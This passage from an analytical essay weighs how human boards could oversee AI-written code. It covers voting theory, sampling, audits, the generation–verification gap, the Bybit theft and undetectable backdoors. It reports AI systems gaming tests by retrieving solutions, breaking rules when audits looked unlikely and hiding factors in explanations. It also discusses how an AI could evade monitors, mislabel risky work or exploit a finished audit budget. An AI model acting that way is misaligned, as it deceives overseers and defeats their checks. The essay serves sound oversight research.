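- Members' chances of being right are independent.

Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to reach the correct decision, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With more votes, the share that are correct settles near the probability that any single vote is correct. Because that probability is above one half, the majority in a large enough group is almost always right.

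If members are more often wrong than right, adding members makes the majority vote less accurate. If each member detects 13.6% of harmful items, a majority vote of three would catch 5% of them, and a majority vote of five would catch 2%. Five independent members as good as the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who caught about 70% of wrong programs before the disputed training, would catch 84% by majority vote.

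High overall accuracy can hide this failure. If one item in a thousand is harmful, a member who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, so she meets Condorcet's condition but never catches a harmful item. A version of the theorem that the encyclopedia calls the Conditional Jury Theorem requires members to be right more often than not in each kind of case, such as both when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent. Board members would therefore have to catch more than half of the harmful items, and neither Anthropic's testers nor the average participant in the experiment with silent faults reached that rate.

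Dietrich (2008) describes another difficulty, which arises when we try to make the independence assumption realistic. Voters who share misleading evidence will err together, so their votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences them in common. But then, in some of the cases we consider, the evidence is misleading and people are usually wrong. Dietrich concludes that we are never justified in assuming both that voters are independent and that they are usually right. The encyclopedia allows one possible exception, where every voter gathers fresh evidence of her own, like doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient.

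A weaker version of the theorem still holds if members are right more often than not in most situations but not all. Larger groups still do better, but they never become infallible, because even an enormous group will be right only about as often as the evidence points to the right answer. A hostile author chooses what evidence the board sees and will choose evidence that points to the wrong answer.

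All this applies to majority voting. If a single objection is enough to block an action, members don't need to be right more than half the time. As long as each member has some independent chance of noticing the problem in a misleading case, a large enough board will probably catch it, but that board will also block nearly everything else.

If the panel is large, a threshold between one objection and a majority can do better than either. The forum post *Hardcode the AGI to need our approval indefinitely?* proposes penalizing an AGI at regular intervals unless a panel votes, perhaps by more than 90%, to reward it instead. Ten objections on a panel of 100 would then block approval. With the illustrative rates used above and independent errors, such a panel would catch 89% of harmful items and block only about 0.1% of harmless ones. This works because the 10% threshold lies between the share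 of members who object to a typical harmless item (3%) and the share who object to a typical harmful one (13.6%).

This is probably the best statistical case for large oversight bodies, but it is hard to reconcile with the every-member rule. A hundred members would need about 167,000 hours between them to read the 500,000 lines. The result also depends heavily on the members' independence. The post argues that an AGI would take a great risk by trying to manipulate the panel, because it would have to win over almost everyone. That would be true if it had to deceive each member separately. But as a commenter points out, the AGI could do things that appear good, or even are good, but make later harm easier to carry out or hide. One such deception could work on the whole panel at once.

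### Who could sit on the board

Most adults can't read a large computer program, so the every-member rule excludes most people from an oversight board. This reduces the board's legitimacy if its decisions affect people who could never join it. The rule may also make the board worse at its job. People with similar technical training are more likely to miss the same things, and expertise in code doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether an action is fair, lawful or worth the risk.

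Political philosophers have a similar dispute about epistocracy, or rule by the more competent. The encyclopedia explains that adding less competent voters to a group lowers the average quality of the votes but also gives the group more chances to outvote individual errors. Either effect can be larger. It also discusses David Estlund, who accepts that some people are more competent than others but rejects epistocracy. He argues that nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. Others argue that excluding people would be unfair even if their incompetence were certain.

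Estlund's argument has less force against a test of code-reading skill, because an examiner can plant faults in a program and count how many a candidate finds. The argument becomes stronger if a board whose members passed such a test also decides what an AI system ought to be allowed to do.

The case for excluding people also depends on the voting rule. In a majority vote, a member who can't read the code may cancel out one who can. If approval must be unanimous, adding members who can't read the code doesn't lower the detection rate, provided the board keeps the same number who can and they don't relax or defer to the new members. Under those conditions, the only harm the new members can do is raise false alarms.

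Members serving under the every-member rule could be taught to read code, but an introductory course probably wouldn't be enough. At the rates Dissanayake and colleagues measured, five independent beginners, any one of whom could block, would catch about 61% of silent faults, roughly as many as one advanced programmer working alone. But those rates come from very few people, and five beginners who had taken the same course might not be independent. Training members to an advanced level would take years, which would again limit who could serve.

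The board could also give its members tools that explain code in ordinary language. These would probably help, but if all five use the same tool, they share its mistakes. A hostile author would then only have to hide the harm from one tool instead of five readers.

The forum post points out that a permanent panel needs a way to choose successors, and that the AGI might try to get its own representative appointed. The author suggests that the panellists could choose their own successors and question one another in person to check that nobody has been compromised. A small pool of qualified candidates would make infiltration easier, because the AGI would have fewer people to influence.

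### Rules that already require more than one person

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the best-known requirement of this sort. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person present must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule is a sensible defence against one disloyal or unstable person. But like NIST's dual authorization, it relies on a procedure known in advance, so neither person has to judge whether the weapon's design is sound.

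The EU's AI Act contains a similar rule for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. Article 14(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, bars users of such a system from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which exempts some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

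The rule isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act moved the start date for this category of system to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports.

Article 14(5) is far easier to satisfy than the every-member rule. The two people check a single match, which may mean comparing two photographs, and they need not understand the software that produced it. Because both must confirm the match, either can stop a mistake. If each wrongly accepted one false match in ten, and their errors were independent, together they would accept one in a hundred. But a false match will usually involve two people who look alike, so if one checker is fooled, the other may well be too, even though they must check "separately" and so can't copy each other.

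Cryptocurrency companies often protect large sums with *multi-signature* approval, where a payment goes through only after several people have signed it electronically. At the exchange Bybit, chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to approve transfers, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack*. On 21 February 2025 they approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own accounts, and thieves took about $1.5 billion. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

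Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes how the thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose website Bybit used to prepare its transfers. They then altered the website's code so that it displayed a legitimate transaction while Bybit's executives were signing a different one. Because the executives all looked at the same false display, the thieves didn't need to corrupt or persuade them individually, and the executives' approvals together offered little more protection than one.

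Each transaction also went to a hardware device, separate from the website, where the signers could have discovered this by verifying the full details. They approved without doing so. In a livestream quoted by American Banker, Zhou later said that this kind of transfer doesn't exactly show the destination and instead "shows a lot of code". He said he had checked the code, but not fully.

An oversight body would be exposed to the same attack if its members read proposed changes through one shared program, particularly if the AI system under review could alter that program. The risk would be lower if some members obtained the files independently and read them on separate machines. They would also need to confirm that the version they read is the version that will run. But Bybit's signers had a separate device, and it didn't help them, because they found the transaction details it showed hard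 to interpret and had little reason to suspect them.

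## Whether checking a result is easier than producing it

Reading the board's 500,000 lines takes far longer than writing them did. Every alternative to full inspection relies on some check that takes much less effort than reading everything and still catches the harm. AI researchers call the difference in effort between producing something and checking it the *generation–verification gap*. They disagree about how common the gap is and whether it remains when the author wants the check to fail.

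### Puzzles, certificates and NP

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. The checker doesn't need to be good at sudoku or know how the solver did it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a much more extreme example, the product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

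In computer science, a yes-or-no question belongs to a class called NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. ("Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.) For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", the completed grid is the certificate. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some answers are much easier to check than to find.

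The common belief that P ≠ NP is of limited help to an oversight body. NP is by definition a class of questions with easily checked answers, so, as AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the belief supports only the modest claim that where verification is easy, it is easier than generation.

NP also guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". Suppose the board's harmful file deletes customer records under one combination of 40 on/off settings. If someone names the combination, a member can confirm the fault by running the program once. But if nobody knows of a fault, ruling one out by trial means running about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take about 35 years at a thousand a second. Studying the code may reveal a shorter argument that it is harmless, but nothing guarantees that a short one exists.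 The board has the harder task of establishing that the change contains no harm anywhere.

Another problem is that "is this safe?" isn't a formally stated question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values. He can't write down a test that the best refrigerator would pass and all others would fail. He couldn't check a purported proof either, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to judge its assumptions. A commenter replied that complexity classes have little to do with this. More computing power wouldn't help, because nobody has turned the refrigerator question into a formal problem.

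A checker can also lack the information needed to judge a result. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. When the product fails, the worker who made one of the connectors can't tell from the failure whether he made it correctly.

The board's definition of harm has the same defect as the refrigerator question, because no program can check whether a member who understood a file would vote no. The members can replace it with a narrower question that a program can check, such as whether the software ever sends data outside the company. They then have to judge for themselves whether that question covers what they care about.

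### Can people check an output that matters?

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) that human checking can't make a very powerful AI system safe to use. He considers a "pivotal act", an action large enough to end the danger from badly designed AGI. If people could already perform such an act, they wouldn't need the AI system, so its plan must draw on facts about the world that they don't know. Without those facts, they can't work out everything the plan would do. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no pivotal output that people could check first and then safely use. He adds that people could foresee every effect of a system's actions only if the system were much weaker than they are in that field.

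He compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. That person couldn't tell why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws that nobody had discovered yet.

Yudkowsky's argument goes too far when applied to honest error. The person from the thirteenth century could build the machine, switch it on and feel the cold air without knowing how it worked, just as someone can check a sudoku without being able to solve one. The argument is much better for plans that people can't try on a small scale or undo afterwards. A pivotal act is presumably such a plan, but most of what an oversight body would approve can be tried on a small scale or undone.

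His argument is stronger when it concerns concealment. He argues that an AI system that understands its situation can choose what to show people, and can hide how much it understands. People then learn from a trial only how the system behaves during trials. For example, a machine that cools the room while inspectors are present may do something else once they leave.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that in virtually every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. He also rejects the search for a single pivotal act, because he thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risks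 convincingly. People could presumably check each of these more easily than a plan to save the world.

Experience in research is good evidence about checking for honest errors, though even these can take a long time to find. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the gap. Readers had the whole argument in front of them, and Kempe wasn't hiding anything.

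Most fields also have experiments that eventually expose a wrong result. Christiano doubts that alignment will automatically have such experiments. In the same post, he writes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it until too late. He expects researchers to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the largest questions. His comparison with research in general is therefore less reassuring about alignment research, the work he and Yudkowsky disagree about.

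The comparison also offers little evidence about concealment, since few researchers design their papers to cause harm after publication. In a later version of his objection, Yudkowsky asks how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI system to give them good ones. He expects training on their judgements to teach the system to exploit the judges' weaknesses instead.

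### An author who wants the check to fail

Wentworth's post gives an example of a task where checking a result is harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one line that prints "hello". But no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

Christiano objected in the comments that an overseer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If she asks for a program that stops and can't follow the one she receives, she can ask for a simpler one. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. She would need very precise instruments to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but she can ask for a taller one.

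Checking that HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless can be difficult, so many websites don't accept it from users. Instead, they accept a much simpler notation in which harmful content is easier to exclude. An oversight body could likewise refuse any code it can't follow, though this would mean rejecting some code that is harmless and useful.

Sending work back is a sensible policy for honest errors, but it works only if the overseer notices that she doesn't understand. The overconfident participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would have had no reason to send anything back.

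Wentworth answers that an adversary will search for a flawed program that looks fine, so the overseer will approve it without asking for a simpler one. He adds that people find reviewing papers easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He also thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given program is secure.

Christiano accepts this about arbitrary software. An attacker can put all his effort into one hiding place, while the defender has to watch everywhere. But Christiano proposes applying the gap a second time. One AI system writes the code, another searches it for flaws, and people check only the flaws that the second system reports. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. (Debate between AI systems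 is an attempt to widen the gap further in this way.)

As evidence, Christiano cites a competition in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they couldn't recognise even when shown them, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano answered that software provides an independent test, because anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

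He seems right about flaws that the finder can demonstrate, including deliberate ones, because the demonstration serves as a certificate that the flaw exists. But another commenter noted that fixing one reported flaw after another never establishes that none are left. When the searching system reports no flaws, the overseer still has to trust it, even though this is the result she most needs to verify.

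How much a check's unreliability matters depends on what happens after a miss. Christiano argues that delegating work to AI systems requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud, as with human fraud. Suppose a check catches one harmful item in five and its errors are independent. If an AI system submits 20 harmful items, the check has about a 99% chance of catching at least one, but on average four will get through before the first catch. An organisation that can repair the damage and then shut the system down may accept those odds, but an 80% chance of missing the harm is far too high for a single irreversible action.

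Wentworth returned to the dispute in his 2024 post, arguing that a single property is enough to block safe delegation if it is hard to verify and people's survival depends on it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving its overseers and whether it builds another AI system. One commenter replied that people can detect some forms of strategic deception. Detecting the simpler forms would show developers which training methods tend to produce deceptive systems, and they could then stop using those methods. This argument is stronger if the easily detected forms appear first.

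One commenter noted that Christiano didn't reply to that post. Some people who share much of his view objected that Wentworth had changed the claim, since checking a result can be easier than producing it and still be hard. For example, it may be hard to notice that a keyboard is bad for the wrists, but it is harder to make a better one from scratch.

That distinction probably explains a good deal of the disagreement, but the weaker claim is little help to an oversight body. Everyday experience compares one person's effort in checking with another person's effort in producing. Reading 500,000 lines of code may well be easier for a person than writing them, but it would still take each board member ten months. Once machines produce the code, the board needs a check it can finish in the hours it has, even if people would have found the code harder to write than to check.

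### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that rules out a perfect, universal checker of programs. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property concerns what programs do, not how their text looks. Course slides from the University of Waterloo state that no general and effective method can decide whether a program has such a property.

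No tool can always determine correctly whether a program will ever send passwords to an outsider. Suppose such a tool existed. Someone could take any program, cut off its access to the network, and add an instruction at the end that sends the passwords. The combined program would send them exactly when the original program finishes, so the tool could determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every case.

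In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem for tools that examine code without running it. They show that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that somebody else has supplied. This gives a board some reason to make the author supply claims about the code along with the code itself.

The theorem still allows proofs that particular programs are safe. It also allows a tool that sometimes answers "don't know", as long as it never wrongly answers "safe". The board can treat "don't know" as a refusal and send the work back, which is Christiano's policy. Machine-checked proofs about programs work this way. If the board has stated the right property, such a tool would handle honest errors and hidden harm equally well, because the proof doesn't depend on why a flaw is there.

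### Flaws that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret key change how a system behaves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a contractor to train a model for deciding loan applications. The contractor wants to be able to control the decision on any application by making a tiny change to it, such as in the last digits of the amount, and the bank wants to know whether he can.

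They prove that the contractor can plant such a backdoor so that no efficient test reveals it. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The theorem has two versions:

- **The bank can only try inputs.** The contractor can put a backdoor in any model of this kind. Without the key, the bank can't feasibly find even one application on which the original model and the altered one disagree. This version assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning electronic signatures that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.
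- **The bank can inspect everything.** It has the model's complete description and the training data, and still can't distinguish an altered model from an honest one. The researchers prove this for two particular kinds of simple model, one trained with a method called random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The first proof assumes that certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, called lattices, are hard to solve. The second assumes that nobody can efficiently find a large, fully connected group hidden in a random network.

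Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers widely accept them, and much of the internet's security depends on digital signatures. The theorem concerns trained models, whose behaviour comes from large tables of numbers, so it doesn't show that a harmful file of ordinary source code can escape every test. The second version also doesn't cover the large language models that write code today.

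The theorem exposes a weakness in Christiano's proposal to apply the generation–verification gap twice. Someone with the key could easily demonstrate the backdoor, but the searching system doesn't have the key and can't feasibly find a demonstration without it. In the first version, the contractor even uses the gap to protect himself, since his method relies on signatures being easy to check and hard to forge. None of this applies to honest errors, because they aren't designed around a secret key.

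### What happens when the checking budget shrinks

The arguments so far leave open how much harder it is to write code than to check it in ordinary programming. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that tested this directly. The researchers started with faults that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They then gave a newer AI reviewer different amounts of computing effort and measured how many of those faults it found again.

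The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults with only a small fraction of the effort that went into writing the code. More effort mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. Trębacz and colleagues explain that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a few well-chosen guesses and checks. This supports Christiano's view, at least for unintentional errors.

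But the reviewer found fewer of the known faults in AI-written code than in code written by people, and its performance fell faster on AI-written code as its budget shrank. The cause is unclear, though the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the AI-written code, and it may tend to overlook the kinds of faults it leaves behind. The saving was smallest on AI-written code, which is what an oversight body most needs to check.

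The experiment also used only faults that somebody had already found. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the new problems a reviewer reports are real unless people check them. It provides even less evidence about faults that every reviewer missed, which would include any that were successfully concealed.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested a coding agent on 500 tasks that each required fixing a fault in real software. Unchecked, the agent solved 75.5% of them. With three attempts per task and a perfect judge to pick the best, it would have solved 82.2%. With an AI model as the judge, it solved 75.9%, at three and a half times the original cost. The AI judge captured only about 6% of the possible gain, a difference small enough to be chance. Checking about 3% of the agent's individual steps did slightly better, at 76.9% for 14% more than the original cost, though the margin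 is again small.

Results are very different where an exact check exists. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that training a model against a program that mathematically decides correctness raised its score on one test from 66.1% to 93.5%. Reports and spreadsheets rarely have such a check. For these, *VeriHarness* (2026) compares several attempts by the same model and handles the claims they disagree on separately from those they agree on. It tests even the agreed claims against evidence, which is sensible because several attempts can share a mistake.

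### Is the gap reversing?

*The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), a paper from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen AI models, argues that for coding agents, reliably checking a sophisticated solution is now harder than producing one, a reversal of the usual pattern. Every check is only a proxy for what people want, and people often can't state what they want until they see a result that lacks it.

The team judges checks by whether they can be used at scale, reflect what people want, and withstand attempts to game them. Software tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but cover little of what people want. AI judges are also easy to run at scale and cover more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. The team considers review by human experts hard to game and true to what people want, but too slow to use at scale. This rating of human review seems generous, given how often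 people miss dangerous commands and silent faults.

The developers rewarded an agent for fixing software bugs whenever its changes passed a set of tests. They found that in about 4% of attempts, the agent retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The tests couldn't detect the retrieval because they examined only the finished code, not how the agent had obtained it.

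The team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and monitored the agent's behaviour as well as its results. Across three sets of tasks, these changes reduced the share that the model passed by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%, and raised the share it solved honestly from 40.22% to 60.53%. But these figures can include only the cheating that someone recognised, so a model that had learned to evade the monitoring would also have a low measured rate of cheating.

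The tests themselves were hard to check. The team used an AI judge to decide whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. Different versions of the judge scored 91 to 95 out of 100 on clarity but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched the instructions, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. An overseer who accepts a program because it passed its tests is relying on those tests to match the instructions.

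The evidence doesn't show that checking a result has generally become harder than producing it. The team didn't compare the effort of producing code with the effort of checking it over time, and OpenAI's experiment found that checking for known faults still took little effort. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, but the theorem has applied to every program since 1953, so it can't explain a recent change.

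The team argues more persuasively that a model trained against a fixed check gets many chances to find the check's weaknesses, and that a more capable model may find some that its predecessor didn't. The team concludes that developers have to keep improving their checks as their models improve. An oversight body would have to do the same, and retest its checks whenever developers replace the model that writes the code.

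## Checking a sample

The most direct way to shorten a check is to read part of the material and draw conclusions about the rest. Accountants and customs officers have always worked this way. For the board of five, a spot check would go as follows:

1. The author hands over the finished change, and the board locks it so that nobody can alter it.
2. Someone numbers the files from 1 to 5,000.
3. A random process that the author can't predict or influence picks the files to read.
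4. Members read those files in full.
5. The board approves, rejects or reads more, under a rule it set beforehand.

The order matters, because an author who knows which files the board will read can put the harm in the others.

If one file among *N* is harmful and the board reads *k* of them at random, then:

*Chance that the sample includes the harmful file = k ÷ N*

Reading a random 50 of the 5,000 files gives a 1% chance of finding harm contained in one file. The average file has 100 lines, so this takes about 17 hours at 300 lines an hour. The every-member rule forbids dividing the reading, but without it, five members who each read a different 50 files would have a 5% chance between them. A 95% chance requires reading 4,750 files, which is almost as much work as reading them all. If the harm is visible only to someone who reads three particular files together, the chance that a random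 50 includes all three is about one in a million.

Frequent faults are another matter. If a share *f* of the files is faulty, then:

*Chance of finding at least one faulty file = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

If 1% of files are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty file. That chance is nearly the same whether the collection has 5,000 files or five million.

If the board reads 300 files and finds nothing wrong, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the files are faulty. That is useful evidence of the author's general standard of work. But 1% of 5,000 files is 50, and the board is worried about a single file, which a sample of 300 would miss 94% of the time.

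These formulas also assume that a member who reads a faulty file notices the fault. If members catch only 39% of faults, as participants did with silent faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the 1% chance falls to 0.4%, and the sample has to grow from 300 to about 770. A board can estimate its own detection rate by planting known faults in the sample. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a related test: periodically sampling completed work and asking the organisation's reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why.

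### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a 1% chance is acceptable depends on how much harm one missed fault can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This definition excludes any situation where the system could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

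He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, *L* the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always did what its overseers wanted, to grow no faster than:

*ρ × L × √T*

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The product ρ × L is roughly the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simple training problems. Christiano expects similar bounds to hold for neural networks but can't prove it.

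Random sampling suits low-stakes work. Suppose an AI agent makes the same $100 mistake in every transaction, and reviewers read a random 1% of transactions and catch every mistake they read. On average, they find the mistake after 100 transactions, when it has cost $10,000. If they catch only 39% of the mistakes they read, the average cost is about $26,000. The organisation then retrains or replaces the agent, and over many years the loss may be small.

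None of this helps if a single transaction sends every customer's password to an outsider. Averaging over many transactions doesn't offset that much harm, and whatever the board learns from it comes too late to prevent it.

Christiano also warns that a world of low-stakes decisions could still be very dangerous. If safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of tiny steps, the situation could deteriorate through steps that people don't understand. More sampling wouldn't fix this, because reviewers would approve the harmful steps they read.

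### Reading the riskiest files first

An agent's work usually mixes low-stakes actions, such as fixing a typo in a help page, with high-stakes ones, such as editing the code that enforces the agent's own permissions. It makes sense to sample the high-stakes actions more heavily.

Suppose somebody labels 100 of the 5,000 files as high-risk because they handle passwords, delete records or send data over the network. The board reads 40 of these and 10 of the other 4,900. If the harmful file is labeled high-risk, the board has a 40% chance of reading it, for the same 17 hours of work. If the labeler missed it, the chance is 0.2%, a fifth of the chance with plain random sampling.

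Using labels to choose which actions to check is likely to help reviewers find honest errors whenever the labels are better than chance. It may be a poor way to find concealed harm, because someone hiding harm will try to put it in actions labelled "routine".

The problem is worse if the AI system under review supplies the information behind the label. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares rules for deciding what to audit when models report which factors influenced their answers. When audits were proportional to what a model reported, simulated models that always chose the report with the highest reward hid factors in 39.7% of cases under two scoring methods and 26.1% under a third. When audits didn't depend on the report, the simulated models' reports were always truthful. A compromise that kept a 10% floor of audits independent of the report produced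 truthful reports 98.4% of the time.

A board that weights its sample by risk should probably keep such a floor too, so that every file has a reasonable chance of selection whatever its label. The floor makes lying about labels less attractive, but it does little to help the board find one mislabelled file among thousands.

### Audits as a deterrent

A tax office audits few returns, yet many people who could cheat don't, partly because they might be among the few. Sampling might likewise prevent harm it would be unlikely to find. The theory comes from *inspection games*, which researchers developed in the 1960s for arms-control treaties and later applied to tax, accounting and pollution. One player decides whether to break a rule, and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. For a rational violator, breaking the rule stops being worthwhile when:

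*Audit probability × penalty > gain from the violation*

The penalty here includes everything the violator loses by getting caught, including the gain itself. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, separate the gain from the fine and allow for inspectors who miss things. The audit probability at which violating stops paying is then:

*gain ÷ (detection rate × (gain + fine))*

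If a violation gains 10 and the fine is 90, a perfect inspector has to audit 10% of the time to deter violations. An inspector who catches 39% of violations has to audit 26% of the time. At 13.6%, the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, that rises to 74%. Below a detection rate of 10%, even auditing everything isn't enough.

The formula also shows that deterrence, like detection by sampling, is weakest when the stakes are highest. As the gain grows far beyond any possible fine, the required audit probability approaches 1 divided by the detection rate, which is more than 100% unless the inspector never misses anything. An AI system would be in this position if succeeding once could put it beyond punishment.

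Inspectors need incentives as well. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to a pair of AI models, one solving problems and the other auditing the answers. If penalties are high and the solver behaves, auditing only uses resources and raises false alarms, so the auditor does less of it, and misbehaviour becomes profitable again. In the equilibrium of the paper's basic model, harsher penalties reduce auditing but not misconduct. Human boards may well cut back on checking too, after a few years of spot checks that find nothing.

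One remedy is to fix the audit schedule in advance, so that the inspector doesn't decide when to inspect. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over four weeks, and a potential violator would lose as much if caught as he would gain otherwise. In von Stengel's model (*Recursive Inspection Games*, 2014), the inspector should inspect in the first week with probability 1/5. If she hasn't used the inspection, she should inspect with probability 1/4 in the second week, 1/3 in the third, and with certainty in the fourth. When the inspector can commit to such a schedule, the potential violator obeys the rule as long as any inspections remain.

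Von Stengel assumes that the inspected party can count the inspector's visits, so it knows when the last inspection has passed and it can violate the rules freely. An oversight body should therefore write a minimum sampling rate into its rules and never let the AI system detect that the year's inspection budget has run out.

### Does an AI system respond to penalties?

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them. Giving them these values could backfire, because an agent that valued its own money might put it ahead of its user's interests, and one that valued its freedom might resist shutdown.

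*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that a penalty can work on an agent that feels no fear, as long as the agent's behavior tends to bring about some goal that the penalty can obstruct. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists possible penalties, including lower scores during training, restricted access and exclusion from a network of other agents.

These penalties work in different ways. Lowering a model's score in training makes the penalised behaviour less likely whether or not the model reasons about consequences. Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentive" only in this sense. Threatening a finished model with exclusion works only if the model takes the threat into account when deciding what to do.

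Some direct evidence about training comes from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small language model to get high scores from an automated scorer, which it did partly through tricks that didn't improve its answers. In some versions, they audited answers at random, replacing the score with one from better scorers and penalizing the model for the difference above a set tolerance. They kept the product of audit probability and penalty size constant, so by the simple theory all the audited versions should have deterred the tricks equally well.

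AI judges compared the model's answers from before and after this training, and preferred the new ones 66.6% of the time when there were no audits. The figure was 67.2% with severe fines on 2% of answers, and 71.4% with mild fines on 20%. Part of the reason seems to be that when fines are rare and very large, a few fined answers dominate each training update. At least for training, frequent mild audits seem to work better than rare severe ones with the same expected fine.

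Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever two scorers disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. These worked about as well per audit as random ones. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, much as taxpayers cluster just below a tax threshold. This could be chance, but a board that uses a fixed, learnable rule to choose what it reads should expect a similar effect. The models were tiny by current standards, and the experiment didn't involve deliberate sabotage.

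Evidence about finished models is more worrying. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company whose instructions said that state regulation required certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the rule was stated alone, eleven of the models obeyed it at least 96% of the time. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, so breaking the rule would save money on average. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4, and by smaller amounts for five others. The remaining five models still complied every time.

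Some models weigh audit probability against gain, roughly as the theory predicts, and stating a weak penalty can be worse than stating none. But the company would have paid the fine, and the models were trying to save the company money, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would respond to a penalty aimed at itself.

Models may also be bad at working out what an audit rule implies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, real models almost always picked the most profitable report when they saw the payoff for each option, but followed the incentive much less closely when they had only a description of the audit rule. A more capable model might be better at working out the incentive from the description, which would make well-designed audits more effective but also increase the danger of badly designed ones.

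*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises developers to keep the scores of safety monitors out of any training signal, because a model trained on them may learn to evade the monitor. This conflicts with using audits as a deterrent during training, because the audit results would have to affect the model's training score. A board could use some audits for training and reserve others to test whether the model had learned to behave well or to hide its misbehavior.

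### Election audits

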